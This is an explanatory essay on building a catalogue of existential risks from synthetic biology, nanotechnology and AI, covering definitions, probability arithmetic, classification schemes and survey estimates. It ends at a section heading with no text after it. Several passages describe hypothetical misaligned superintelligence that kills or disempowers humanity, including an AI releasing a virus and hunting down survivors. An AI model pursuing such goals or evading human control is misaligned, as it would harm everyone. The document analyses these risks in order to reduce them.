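# Cataloguing existential risks from synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, and choosing interventions that reduce several at once

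## What a catalogue of existential risks is for

A catalogue of existential risks is a table of the ways in which humanity could die out or lose its future for good. Each entry covers one risk: how it would come about, how likely it is, how likely it would be to kill everyone, and what people could do to lower those chances. Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and attention for these risks, and a common table lets them compare how much different actions would reduce them.

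### Existential risk, global catastrophe and extinction

The concept of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by intensity and by scope, which can be personal, local or global (affecting all of humankind). A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or at least cope with it, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or, in Bostrom's words, "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

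The US Congress adopted a narrower definition than Bostrom's in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but only a global catastrophe under the Act.

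The case for the wider definition rests largely on examples like that dictatorship. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. Most of the damage came when the regime locked itself in, because after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the lock-in as the catastrophe, while a definition limited to extinction would count only the eruption. But Bostrom's definition works less well in a second case, in which people keep a slight chance of escape. If they do escape, the loss was never permanent, so the definition excludes the takeover even though there was every reason to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt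 and Ord therefore propose counting any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction should count as an existential catastrophe. It also would not be a loss in itself if our descendants evolved so far that biologists would class them as a new species. Greaves also notes that some ethical theories do not rate premature extinction as enormously bad. People who hold such theories may still want a word for a permanent tyranny.

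Applying the wider definition requires some view of what makes a future worth having. Cremer and Kemp criticise the field on this ground in *Democratising Risk*. They call its dominant approach "techno-utopian" and say it defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, not by extinction. Baum and Barrett (2018) object to the wording in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that a permanent reduction in potential is not "existential" in any meaningful sense. The terms are used even more loosely in the debate over AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites prominent texts that use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" more or less as synonyms, and proposes reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that is the meaning,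 since everyone understands it.

A catalogue can use "existential risk" in Bostrom's wide sense and "extinction" for the death of everyone. Without the wide sense, it would leave out some of the outcomes from artificial intelligence that worry people most, because everyone survives them.

"Global catastrophe" is even vaguer. Baum and Barrett report that Atkinson set the threshold in 1999 at the death of a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people today. In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković set the minimum somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths, or between a billion and a trillion dollars of damage. More recent papers on AI also use different thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths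 as an example. Baum and Barrett rightly call the older thresholds arbitrary, but a catalogue still needs one, because the likelihood of a catastrophe can't be estimated without it.

A catalogue of existential risks should include catastrophes that leave survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between 99% of humanity dying and everyone dying is much larger than the difference between no one dying and 99% dying. Baum and Barrett reply that this assumes the remaining 1% would quickly rebuild. If survivors never rebuilt and lived on in a diminished state until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years or so, the loss would be comparable to extinction.

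### Three technologies

Baum and Barrett group artificial intelligence and biotechnology under "technology disasters", in which a few actions can have a large global effect. Molecular manufacturing also fits this description. Climate change does not, because it results from a very large number of small actions.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of living things or parts of them. The same skills that produce vaccines and useful microbes could produce a disease worse than any in nature. Bostrom worried about a "doomsday virus" in the hands of "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic", and also about accidents. He gave the example of Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead made a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The case shows that competent people can make something far deadlier than they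 intended. It is not evidence that an engineered disease could kill everyone, because the strain does not affect humans.

Molecular manufacturing, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed use of programmable machines to build products atom by atom. Nobody has built such a system. Bostrom nonetheless put its deliberate misuse first in his list of sudden routes to extinction, which he ordered roughly by probability and offered as a basis for discussion. He imagined self-copying machines the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter and consume the biosphere. He thought that such a weapon would be easier to develop than a defence, and that regulators would struggle to control it because it requires no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous facilities. He was less concerned about an accident of the same kind, the "gray goo" of popular accounts, because engineers could avoid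 self-replication or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. He also took seriously the possibility of an arms race between states that have the technology, in which each side would have strong incentives to strike first.

Advanced artificial intelligence here means software that can plan and act across many fields about as well as people or better. Its most extreme form is superintelligence, which Baum and Barrett define as AI with much-greater-than-human intelligence. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it are enough to make an AI dangerous, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add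 routes in which the AI has no bad goal: people misuse it, organisations deploy it carelessly, or competitors rush. They also describe an outcome without any disaster, in which people hand over so much authority that they permanently lose their influence over the future, possibly while living in material comfort. They argue that anyone who claims AI could cause extinction has to justify each step separately, including why nobody would manage to intervene, adapt or survive. This is also a good standard for claims about synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

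### The table and its arithmetic

With the cells still empty, the catalogue looks like this.

| Entry | Cause and pathway | Likelihood | Extinction odds | Interventions | Effect of each intervention on every entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic biology | | | | | |
| Molecular manufacturing | | | | | |
| Artificial intelligence | | | | | |

The pathway is the chain of events from a first cause to a global catastrophe or to extinction. Authors disagree about where one risk ends and another begins, so a real table would probably have more than one row per technology. Likelihood is the probability that the catastrophe happens within a stated period, such as a century. Extinction odds are the probability that everyone dies, given that the catastrophe has happened. An intervention is any action, policy or technology meant to lower one of those two probabilities. The last column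 is itself a grid, with a cell for each pairing of an intervention with a risk. Some cells may show an increase in risk, because an action that lowers one risk can raise another.

The two probability columns follow from the way a disaster grows. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask of every extinction risk how it starts to cause damage, how it reaches global scale, and how it then reaches everyone. The likelihood column takes in the first two stages and the extinction odds take in the third. Since nobody can reach the third stage without passing through the second, the probability of extinction from one entry is a simple product:

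risk from an entry = likelihood × extinction odds

To combine entries, suppose first that they are independent, so that one catastrophe makes another neither more nor less likely. If the risks from the separate entries are r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the chance that at least one of them ends in extinction is

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

When every r is small, this is very nearly the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Three invented entries show how it works.

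| Invented entry | Likelihood this century | Extinction odds | Risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| B | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| C | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

The sum is 0.31%, and the exact formula gives 0.3098%. (Adding is inaccurate for large risks. Two independent risks of 40% each add up to 80%, but the chance that at least one occurs is 64%.) A is by far the most likely catastrophe, but it contributes only about a thirtieth of the total extinction risk. Halving the likelihood of A would take 0.005 percentage points off the total. An intervention that lowered the extinction risk from all three entries by a tenth, perhaps a programme of food reserves, would take off 0.031 points, about six times as much. Somebody who studied only A would prefer the first intervention, because it reduces the risk from A more.

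Using the product also avoids some of the problems with choosing a threshold. Suppose that a disease has a 20% chance of killing at least ten million people this century and a 1% chance of killing at least a quarter of humanity. If the chance that such an outbreak leads to extinction is 0.1% at the lower threshold, it must be 2% at the higher one, because the product is 0.02% in both cases. The choice of threshold therefore doesn't affect the extinction figure as long as both columns use the same one. Multiplying 20% from one source by 2% from another would give 0.4%, which is twenty times too high. Both columns must also cover the same period, since a probability over thirty years and a probability over a century are different quantities.

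The product leaves out every existential catastrophe that people survive. A permanent dictatorship adds nothing to the probability of extinction, and neither does the comfortable loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. A careful catalogue would have another column for these outcomes, giving the probability of a permanent loss of potential without extinction. That column would also need a rule for slow cases, which may never involve anything that looks like a global catastrophe. The omission is probably modest for synthetic biology, but the omitted outcomes could make up most of the existential risk from AI.

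### Why one table

Baum and Barrett reduce the exercise to four questions: what the risks are, how big they are, what actions can reduce them, and by how much. The catalogue covers the first with its entries and their pathways, the second with its two probability columns, and the other two with the interventions and their effects. Congress asked something close to the second question in the 2022 Act. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Report required* calls for expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the first assessment under this requirement.

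People who list dangers tend to stop once they have ranked them by size. Baum and Barrett argue that this is too early, because the largest risk is not necessarily the best one to spend money on. There may be no known way to reduce it, or every known way may be very expensive, while a smaller risk may have a cheap remedy.

The other argument for a single table is that some actions affect several risks. Spare capacity in supply chains would help after a pandemic, a war or an asteroid strike, since each could damage factories, halt shipping or keep workers at home. If a separate office handles each risk, each will count only part of the benefit and may reject a measure that is worth its cost overall. But Baum and Barrett doubt that such resilience would do much against a superintelligence that kills people in pursuit of its goals however they resist, so a planner who assumed that a broad measure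 reduced every risk in the table would overrate it. Avoiding both mistakes requires the table to list a measure's effect on each risk separately.

Because risks interact, and actions do too, Baum and Barrett revise their original questions to ask about systems of risk instead of single risks, and about sets of actions that reduce the total. This is harder than summing independent risks. It also means that a row in the catalogue can no longer give the size of one risk on its own, because that size depends on the others.

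## What counts as one risk

The number of risks in a catalogue depends on what counts as one risk. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, part of a running literature review on societal collapse, collects lists of possible catastrophes that vary widely in length. Tähtinen and colleagues read 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises. A team writing for the United Nations disaster risk office started from 302 hazards and picked out ten with particular potential to escalate into a global catastrophe. Sepasspour identified the eight global catastrophic risks mentioned most often in 31 books and seven reports: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions.

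Some of the difference comes from how severe a risk must be to be listed. The 153 crises include stock market crashes and poor access to broadband, which nobody expects to end humanity. The lists also differ in what they count as one risk. The UN list's volcanic entry is "volcanic aerosols", the sunlight-blocking particles that come midway through the chain of events. The same team treats AI as a driver that affects many hazards, while Sepasspour gives it its own entry.

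### Lists by cause

Bostrom's 2002 list sorts existential risks first by how they end and then by what causes them. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity can never develop into what he calls posthumanity, a far more capable civilisation that he thinks technology could make possible. A shriek is a posthuman future that achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value. Bangs belong in the extinction columns of a catalogue, and most of the others belong in the extra column for a permanent loss of potential without extinction.

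Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among the bangs and nuclear war second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down was third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth and an accident with nanotechnology sixth. Natural disease and asteroids ranked lower.

Even this list does not divide risks consistently. Nanotechnology has two rows, one for misuse and one for accidents, but engineered disease has a single row that covers both a terrorist's virus and a laboratory mistake like the Australian mousepox. AI appears under more than one kind of ending. It is a bang if it kills everyone, and in Moore's (2016) summary of the list it also leads to two of the shrieks. In one, a badly designed superintelligence rules over miserable people forever. In the other, a small group keeps control of the first superintelligent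 computer and uses it to rule everybody else.

These choices can reverse a ranking. If nanotechnology has a 1.0% chance of causing extinction this century and engineered disease has a 0.8% chance, nanotechnology ranks first. Splitting nanotechnology into misuse at 0.6% and accidents at 0.4% puts engineered disease first instead. The total is 1.8% either way, but a reader who looks only at the top of the second list would wrongly conclude that engineered disease is a greater risk than nanotechnology. The line between misuse and accident is also less clear than two separate rows suggest. Bostrom pointed out that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a risk of accidental war, and that military nanotechnology could create the same kind of danger.

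### Sorting by what fails and how it spreads

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts scenarios by how they cause harm, dividing each into three parts: the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure globally, and people's failure to prevent or contain it. A critical system is any system or process that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper divides these systems into seven groups. The lower ones, such as cells and organs, keep individual people alive. The higher ones, which include ecosystems and sociotechnological systems such as food supply and health care, keep the population at its present size.

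The mechanisms of spread fall into three groups. In the first, an event is global from the start, or wind and water carry its effects. In the second, it travels through human networks such as airlines and the internet. The third group is replicators, which copy themselves and can be biological (a bacterium), digital (a computer worm) or cultural (an ideology).

An engineered pathogen's place in this scheme depends on what it damages, how it spreads and what failure let it out. Avin and colleagues put a natural pandemic under anatomical systems, and an engineered one would attack the body in the same way. The pathogen spreads as a biological replicator, but it may also drift through the air, and passengers carry it from one continent to another, so it occupies several cells at once. If enough workers fall ill or stay at home, hospitals and power stations may fail as well, which adds cells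 among the sociotechnological systems. A long loss of water or electricity could do more harm than the disease itself. In one of Avin and colleagues' examples of a failure, the designs and equipment for do-it-yourself biology have spread so widely that somebody can make a pathogen at home and release it, by accident or on purpose.

An engineered disease of wheat or rice would belong elsewhere in the grid, because it attacks the food supply rather than the human body. One technology can therefore produce scenarios that have little in common except that they originate in a laboratory.

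Weaponised AI is harder to place because the term doesn't specify what the AI does. If a government builds one to attack computer networks, the systems that fail are sociotechnological: health services, security, power plants and mines. The attack spreads through digital networks at the speed of communication, and faster and further if the software copies itself. Prevention could fail because nobody repaired a flaw, or because a government deployed the weapon before it could control it. If the same AI helped soldiers make a virus, the scenario would be classified in the same cells as the pathogen.

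Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars are unrelated causes, but they share a cell because they do harm in the same way. An asteroid throws up dust, an eruption ash and gas, and burning cities soot. In each case the atmosphere spreads the material around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, harvests fail and people starve. The small grid below sorts the scenarios discussed so far by this reasoning. The grid of Avin and colleagues covers eight scenarios and many more systems.

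| Critical system | Wind and water | Human networks | Replicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human body | Engineered pathogen | Engineered pathogen | Engineered pathogen |
| Food supply | Asteroid, volcano, nuclear war | | Engineered crop disease |
| Power and health services | | Weaponised AI, engineered pathogen | Weaponised AI, engineered pathogen |

Avin and colleagues argue that ways to produce food without sunlight deserve more attention when all three causes are counted together, and their second table sorts interventions in the same way. They add that a measure isn't a priority just because it helps against several risks, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

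The shared cell is still a poor replacement for three separate rows. A rocket might deflect an asteroid and a treaty might prevent a nuclear war, but neither would stop a volcano, and the three events have different likelihoods. They share the steps that follow once the sky has darkened, which mainly affect the odds of extinction. This suggests using rows by cause for the likelihood column, and the grid to find where the extinction odds of several rows depend on the same thing.

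Risks in the same cell may still need different remedies. Bostrom mentioned that self-copying machines might destroy the biosphere by blocking out sunlight, which would put molecular manufacturing in the same cell as an asteroid impact. Food grown without sunlight would help less against the machines than after an impact, because the machines could keep multiplying and consume the food too.

Avin and colleagues did not extend their table to the third part, the failures of prevention. They thought this was possible in principle but difficult in practice, because failures divide scenarios much more finely than systems and mechanisms do. Their table has one entry for a natural pandemic, but preventing a pandemic that follows from too little spending on animal disease surveillance is very different from preventing one that starts with a laboratory escape. Laboratory accidents can be divided further,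 according to whether a technician lacked skill, the institution had too few staff or bad incentives, or nobody above the institution enforced the rules.

Seven groups of systems and three groups of mechanisms make 21 cells. The classification also has four levels of failure: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond institutional. Since several levels can fail in the same disaster, each cell has 15 possible combinations of failures, making 315 in all. Dividing the broad groups into particular systems would increase the total.

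Even so, the missing dimension may be the most useful one for prevention. Before the Fukushima accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also promoted nuclear technology. A ministry could easily create the same conflict of interest in biotechnology or AI. A table of failures would group these cases, which a list of causes puts under separate headings.

### Hazards, vulnerability and exposure

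A list of causes has another weakness, which Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, describe with a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is how much of a vulnerable system the hazard can reach, and in what way. An earthquake is a hazard, but it is a risk only to a city that stands in an earthquake zone and has buildings that would collapse. Taken literally, the formula risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure means that halving the vulnerability lowers the risk as much as halving the hazard.

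Liu and colleagues argue that researchers on existential risk have concentrated on hazards, and above all on single events that kill people by a direct route. Civilisations have often collapsed more slowly, and a small shock can be enough to bring down a system that is already weak. Their "boring apocalypses" are collapses of this type. They classify vulnerabilities by how people came to have them:

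- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as our constant need for food, water and air.
- Passive ones come from something people failed to do. The world has no asteroid defence, for example.
- Active ones are side effects of what people do. Farmers across the world grow the same few staple crops, so one engineered crop disease could do damage everywhere.
- Intended ones exist because somebody wants them. Intelligence services keep quiet about flaws in critical software so that they can exploit them later.

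The wider view includes AI dangers that a list of sudden disasters would miss. Liu and colleagues give the examples of unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. None would kill humanity, but together they could damage trust and international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with synthetic biology or climate change.

They concede that some hazards would be enough on their own to cause an existential catastrophe, so they do not think the field has been looking in the wrong places. They also concede that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made our region of space uninhabitable, because no society could be robust enough to survive.

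Other researchers have gone further towards studying whole systems. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, follow Beard and Torres in dividing the field's history into three overlapping waves. In the first, worried scientists typically started from one event and traced a simple chain, such as nuclear war leading to firestorms, soot and famine. Philosophers, including Bostrom, then gave the field its definitions. More recent researchers come from many disciplines and treat catastrophe as a property of complex, highly connected systems. On this view, most of the danger arises inside the global system of trade, travel, power and politics, which produces weapons and new technologies and can spread a local failure worldwide through its connections. Taken to its conclusion, this view implies that humanity faces one total risk with many contributors, rather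 than separate risks that can be listed.

Research on extinction gives this some support. A 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, which Existential Crunch summarises, finds that most single catastrophes would leave people alive somewhere, for instance in Australia after a supervolcano cooled the Earth. He worries more about power and food supplies failing one after another and leaving the survivors less able to withstand the next disaster.

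A catalogue still needs countable entries. An expert can estimate the chance that an engineered disease kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, because people could check afterwards whether it had happened. Nobody can give a probability for "dependence on a few staple crops", because it is a condition, not an event. Liu and colleagues' categories also overlap. They list misaligned AI among the intended vulnerabilities, and elsewhere name AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as technologies that pose existential hazards. That overlap is harmless in a framework meant to suggest new policies, but a table of probabilities would list the same danger twice.

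The best compromise is to keep events as rows and record vulnerability and exposure as steps in each event's pathway. Dependence on a few crops would then appear in the pathways for crop disease, volcanoes and nuclear war, and a measure that reduced it would count in all three. Another row can cover collapses caused by several smaller shocks, with no dominant cause. Without that row the table would leave out the boring apocalypses, though experts would find it very hard to rate.

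### A pathogen designed with AI

Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a virus and then releases it, and the disease spreads around the world. A biologist would put this under synthetic biology, and an AI specialist might put it under AI misuse. Some lists give it its own row. Existential Crunch describes a survey in which 32 scientists picked 15 neglected global risks, one of which is "AI in Bioengineering Arms Races". Anyone who adds that row to a table that already has rows for AI and biotechnology could count the same disaster three times.

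Invented figures show the size of the error.

| Invented pathway | Risk of extinction this century |
| --- | --- |
| People release a pathogen designed without AI | 0.20% |
| People release a pathogen designed with AI | 0.10% |
| AI causes extinction without any such pathogen | 0.50% |

Humanity can only die out once, so the three pathways exclude each other and the total is 0.80%. Now suppose that two teams fill in the catalogue separately. The biology team includes every engineered pathogen and reports 0.30%. The AI team includes every catastrophe in which AI played a part and reports 0.60%. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 0.90%, because each contains the same 0.10%. The formula for independent risks doesn't help. It gives 0.898%, since it subtracts only the tiny chance that two unrelated catastrophes both occur. The correct calculation subtracts the whole overlap:

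P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If each team assumes that the other has covered the shared case, the error goes the other way and the total falls to 0.70%.

Double counting also exaggerates the value of interventions. A measure that halved the risk from AI-designed pathogens would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points. If both teams counted that reduction, it would appear to be 0.10 points, and the measure might be funded in place of a better one.

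**The catalogue lists each pathway once, in the row for whatever people would have to stop to end the catastrophe once it is under way. If they would have to stop two things and one directs the other, the pathway goes in the row for the one that directs.** When people release a virus that they designed with AI, the pathway belongs to biology, because doctors and governments would have to stop the virus and switching off the AI would achieve nothing. If a superintelligence releases a virus because it wants humanity out of the way, the pathway belongs to AI, because the superintelligence could try something else after the virus was stopped. By the same rule, a nuclear war that begins with an error in AI warning software goes under nuclear war, and self-copying machines that people design with AI and release go under molecular manufacturing.

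Sorting risks by whatever physically kills people would leave the AI row almost empty, since a hostile AI would have to use disease, weapons, machines or hunger. Sorting by the earliest cause would overfill it. As scientists and soldiers use AI for more of their work, more catastrophes would move into the AI row, even those that nobody could stop by controlling an AI. The rule above also groups together pathways with similar extinction odds. A hostile AI could look for the people a virus had missed, so a pandemic it caused should be estimated separately from one that involved no hostile AI, even if the virus is identical.

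Each row should also note how much of its risk depends on technologies from other rows. In the example, the biology row would read "0.30%, of which 0.10 points involve AI". A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing misuse needs the 0.10 figure. Adding it to the AI row's 0.50% gives the total risk in which AI plays a part, 0.60%, but adding that total to the biology row would count the 0.10 points twice.

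Some cases are still hard to classify. A terrorist might give an AI agent an order, and the agent might then continue by itself until it had killed everyone. The rule puts this under AI, although a person started it. If a nuclear war killed most people and an unrelated engineered disease killed the survivors, neither row would describe the pathway properly, so it should go only in the row for combined shocks.

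### Risks that nobody has listed

A rule against double counting does not address risks missing from the table. Bostrom included an entry called "Something unforeseen" because he thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk. He ranked it seventh among the bangs, above natural disease and asteroids. He also listed hazards, including solar flares, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes, that he had considered but left out because they seemed too unlikely to end humanity.

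Later authors have made different choices. Sepasspour's eight most frequently mentioned risks include supervolcanoes but not molecular manufacturing, the first entry on Bostrom's list. A risk's presence on a well-known list is therefore weak evidence of its size, though the lists have different purposes and the change doesn't prove that anyone was wrong.

One response is to list more scenarios, as Turchin's roadmap does with its 100 doomsday scenarios. Avin and colleagues suggest a more systematic search, in which researchers combine the categories of their grid and look for scenarios that fit the little-studied cells. One of their examples is a virus that affects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents. Both parts of that scenario are familiar, but somebody who thinks of pandemics only as human diseases might never combine them. Avin and colleagues also propose that specialists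 in each system and mechanism write short summaries of the evidence, which editors would combine in a central collection and keep up to date.

The method can find new combinations of known parts, but not a part that nobody has thought of. A grid drawn up in 1900 would have had no category for digital replicators, because there were no computers for them to infect, and combining the other categories would not have produced one. Avin and colleagues accept that even an exhaustive search of their grid would not rule out surprises. The grid also generates candidates without any measure of how likely they are, and many combinations will be physically impossible or harmless, so a full table does not indicate great danger.

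A catalogue should therefore keep a row for unforeseen risks and give it a probability above zero, even though the figure can be little more than a guess. Leaving it blank would in effect set the probability to zero, which almost nobody would defend. The only interventions that can go in this row are measures that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as food reserves, and research that might identify a danger well enough to give it its own row.

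## Likelihood and the odds of extinction

Most published probabilities for existential risks are guesses of varying quality. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 such figures for 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an argument.

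### Ways to arrive at a probability

Researchers can estimate the probability of large asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions from how often craters and layers of ash show they have happened. Nobody has released self-copying machines or built a hostile superintelligence, so a probability for those events can only be a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in.

Beard and colleagues informally rated the available methods on a scale from very low to high. The table gives their ratings for rigour and handling of uncertainty. The last column adds what each method could contribute to a catalogue.

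| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Likelihood of events with smaller precedents |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Finding the steps that matter in a pathway |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | The same, where steps affect each other |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Pandemics, climate change, asteroids |
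| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | A starting point for discussion |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | The spread of opinion on any row |
| Structured elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Both probability columns, with reasons |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Near misses |

A researcher can estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record by fitting a curve to smaller events and extrapolating. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve, because there are no data on events that large. Another approach breaks an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory requires an infected worker and then a failure to contain the infection. Beard and colleagues report that two teams applied the same simple model to influenza research and got answers that differed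 by a factor of more than ten million.

A fault tree is a more thorough version of the same idea. It starts from the catastrophe and works backwards, joining conditions with "and" where all of them must hold and with "or" where any one is enough. Independent probabilities multiply at an "and" and roughly add at an "or" if they are small. Researchers have drawn such trees for nuclear war and for AI. The trees show which steps an intervention could block, but they handle dependence badly. If one budget cut weakens two safeguards, multiplying their separate failure rates gives a figure that is far too low. Bayesian networks deal with this by making the probability of each condition depend on the others, but somebody has to supply those conditional probabilities. Nobody had applied such a network directly to existential risk when Beard and colleagues wrote.

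Epidemiologists and climate scientists have detailed models that they can adapt to extreme cases. No comparable models exist for AI or molecular manufacturing, so ratings of their risks depend on opinion, which can be collected with more or less care. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a set of questions, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers.

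How experts are questioned can matter just as much. When David Manheim asked experts on infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to deny that it could happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, they gave useful answers that broadly agreed. One expert still called it impossible, but now argued that public health services would always stop such a disease. The experts refused to let Manheim quote them because they thought that even discussing the subject could damage their reputations.

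A drawback of prediction markets is that nobody could collect winnings from a bet that humanity will die out. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on near misses instead, such as whether a large asteroid will pass inside the Moon's orbit.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

Past frequencies also systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing. People can only observe a past in which their ancestors survived, so their records can't include such a catastrophe, however likely it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this the *anthropic shadow*.

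Suppose that life begins on 1,000 planets, each with a 90% chance of a sterilising asteroid impact before scientists can evolve. About 100 planets go on to produce scientists, none of whom finds a sterilising impact in their planet's past. If the chance were 1%, about 990 planets would produce scientists, and they would find no such impact either. The scientists therefore can't tell from this record alone whether the chance was 90% or 1%. They could argue that their own existence is a sign of safety, because there are many more scientists when the chance is lower, but that inference is contested in probability theory.

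The effect is weaker for catastrophes that people might survive. If an event had a probability P of happening in some past period, and our ancestors would have survived it with probability Q, the share of surviving histories that contain the event is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, only 9% of surviving histories contain the event. An estimate based on that share would understate the true probability by a factor of more than five.

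This matters most for the natural risks that people compare with new technologies. The three technologies have no long record to distort, but by the same reasoning, the fact that technology has not killed everyone so far is little reassurance. Near misses are more informative. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's example of an asteroid with a 0.4% chance of striking in any year. A century of records has about a two in three chance of containing no strike, but it may well contain several near misses. Contained laboratory leaks could provide similar evidence for synthetic biology.

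### The Oxford survey of 2008

The best-known figures come from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reports the results of an informal questionnaire circulated at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The first three columns below give the median answers, and the last divides the extinction figure by the billion-death figure.

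| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ billion dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
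| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom said that readers should treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians, since some people may have meant a blank as zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when its parts are listed separately. Their list split nanotechnology into weapons and accidents. It also included all wars, with a 4% chance of extinction, a category that overlaps with nuclear war and presumably with nanotechnology weapons. Adding up the estimates would therefore count some disasters twice.

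The last column estimates the extinction odds. For any one respondent, the division would give the exact odds, but it is less reliable with medians, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. An example with three invented respondents shows how far off the result can be.

| Invented respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Own extinction odds |
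| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The medians of the first two columns are 10% and 1%, so their ratio is 10%. But the median of the respondents' own odds is 25%, and nobody in the group believes 10%. Beard and colleagues make the same point about surveys that ask separately how likely superintelligence is and how likely it would be to kill everyone. Multiplying the two medians can give a very different result from the group's median for extinction.

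The 100% for AI therefore doesn't show that every participant in Oxford thought an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and different views could easily produce two medians of 5%. The column does support a rough ordering. Participants seem to have thought that a catastrophe from AI or nanotechnology would be much harder to survive than a pandemic, and that an engineered pandemic would be harder to survive than a natural one. They rated a natural pandemic the most likely of the six to kill a million people and the least likely to kill everyone.

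### Ord's table and the database of estimates

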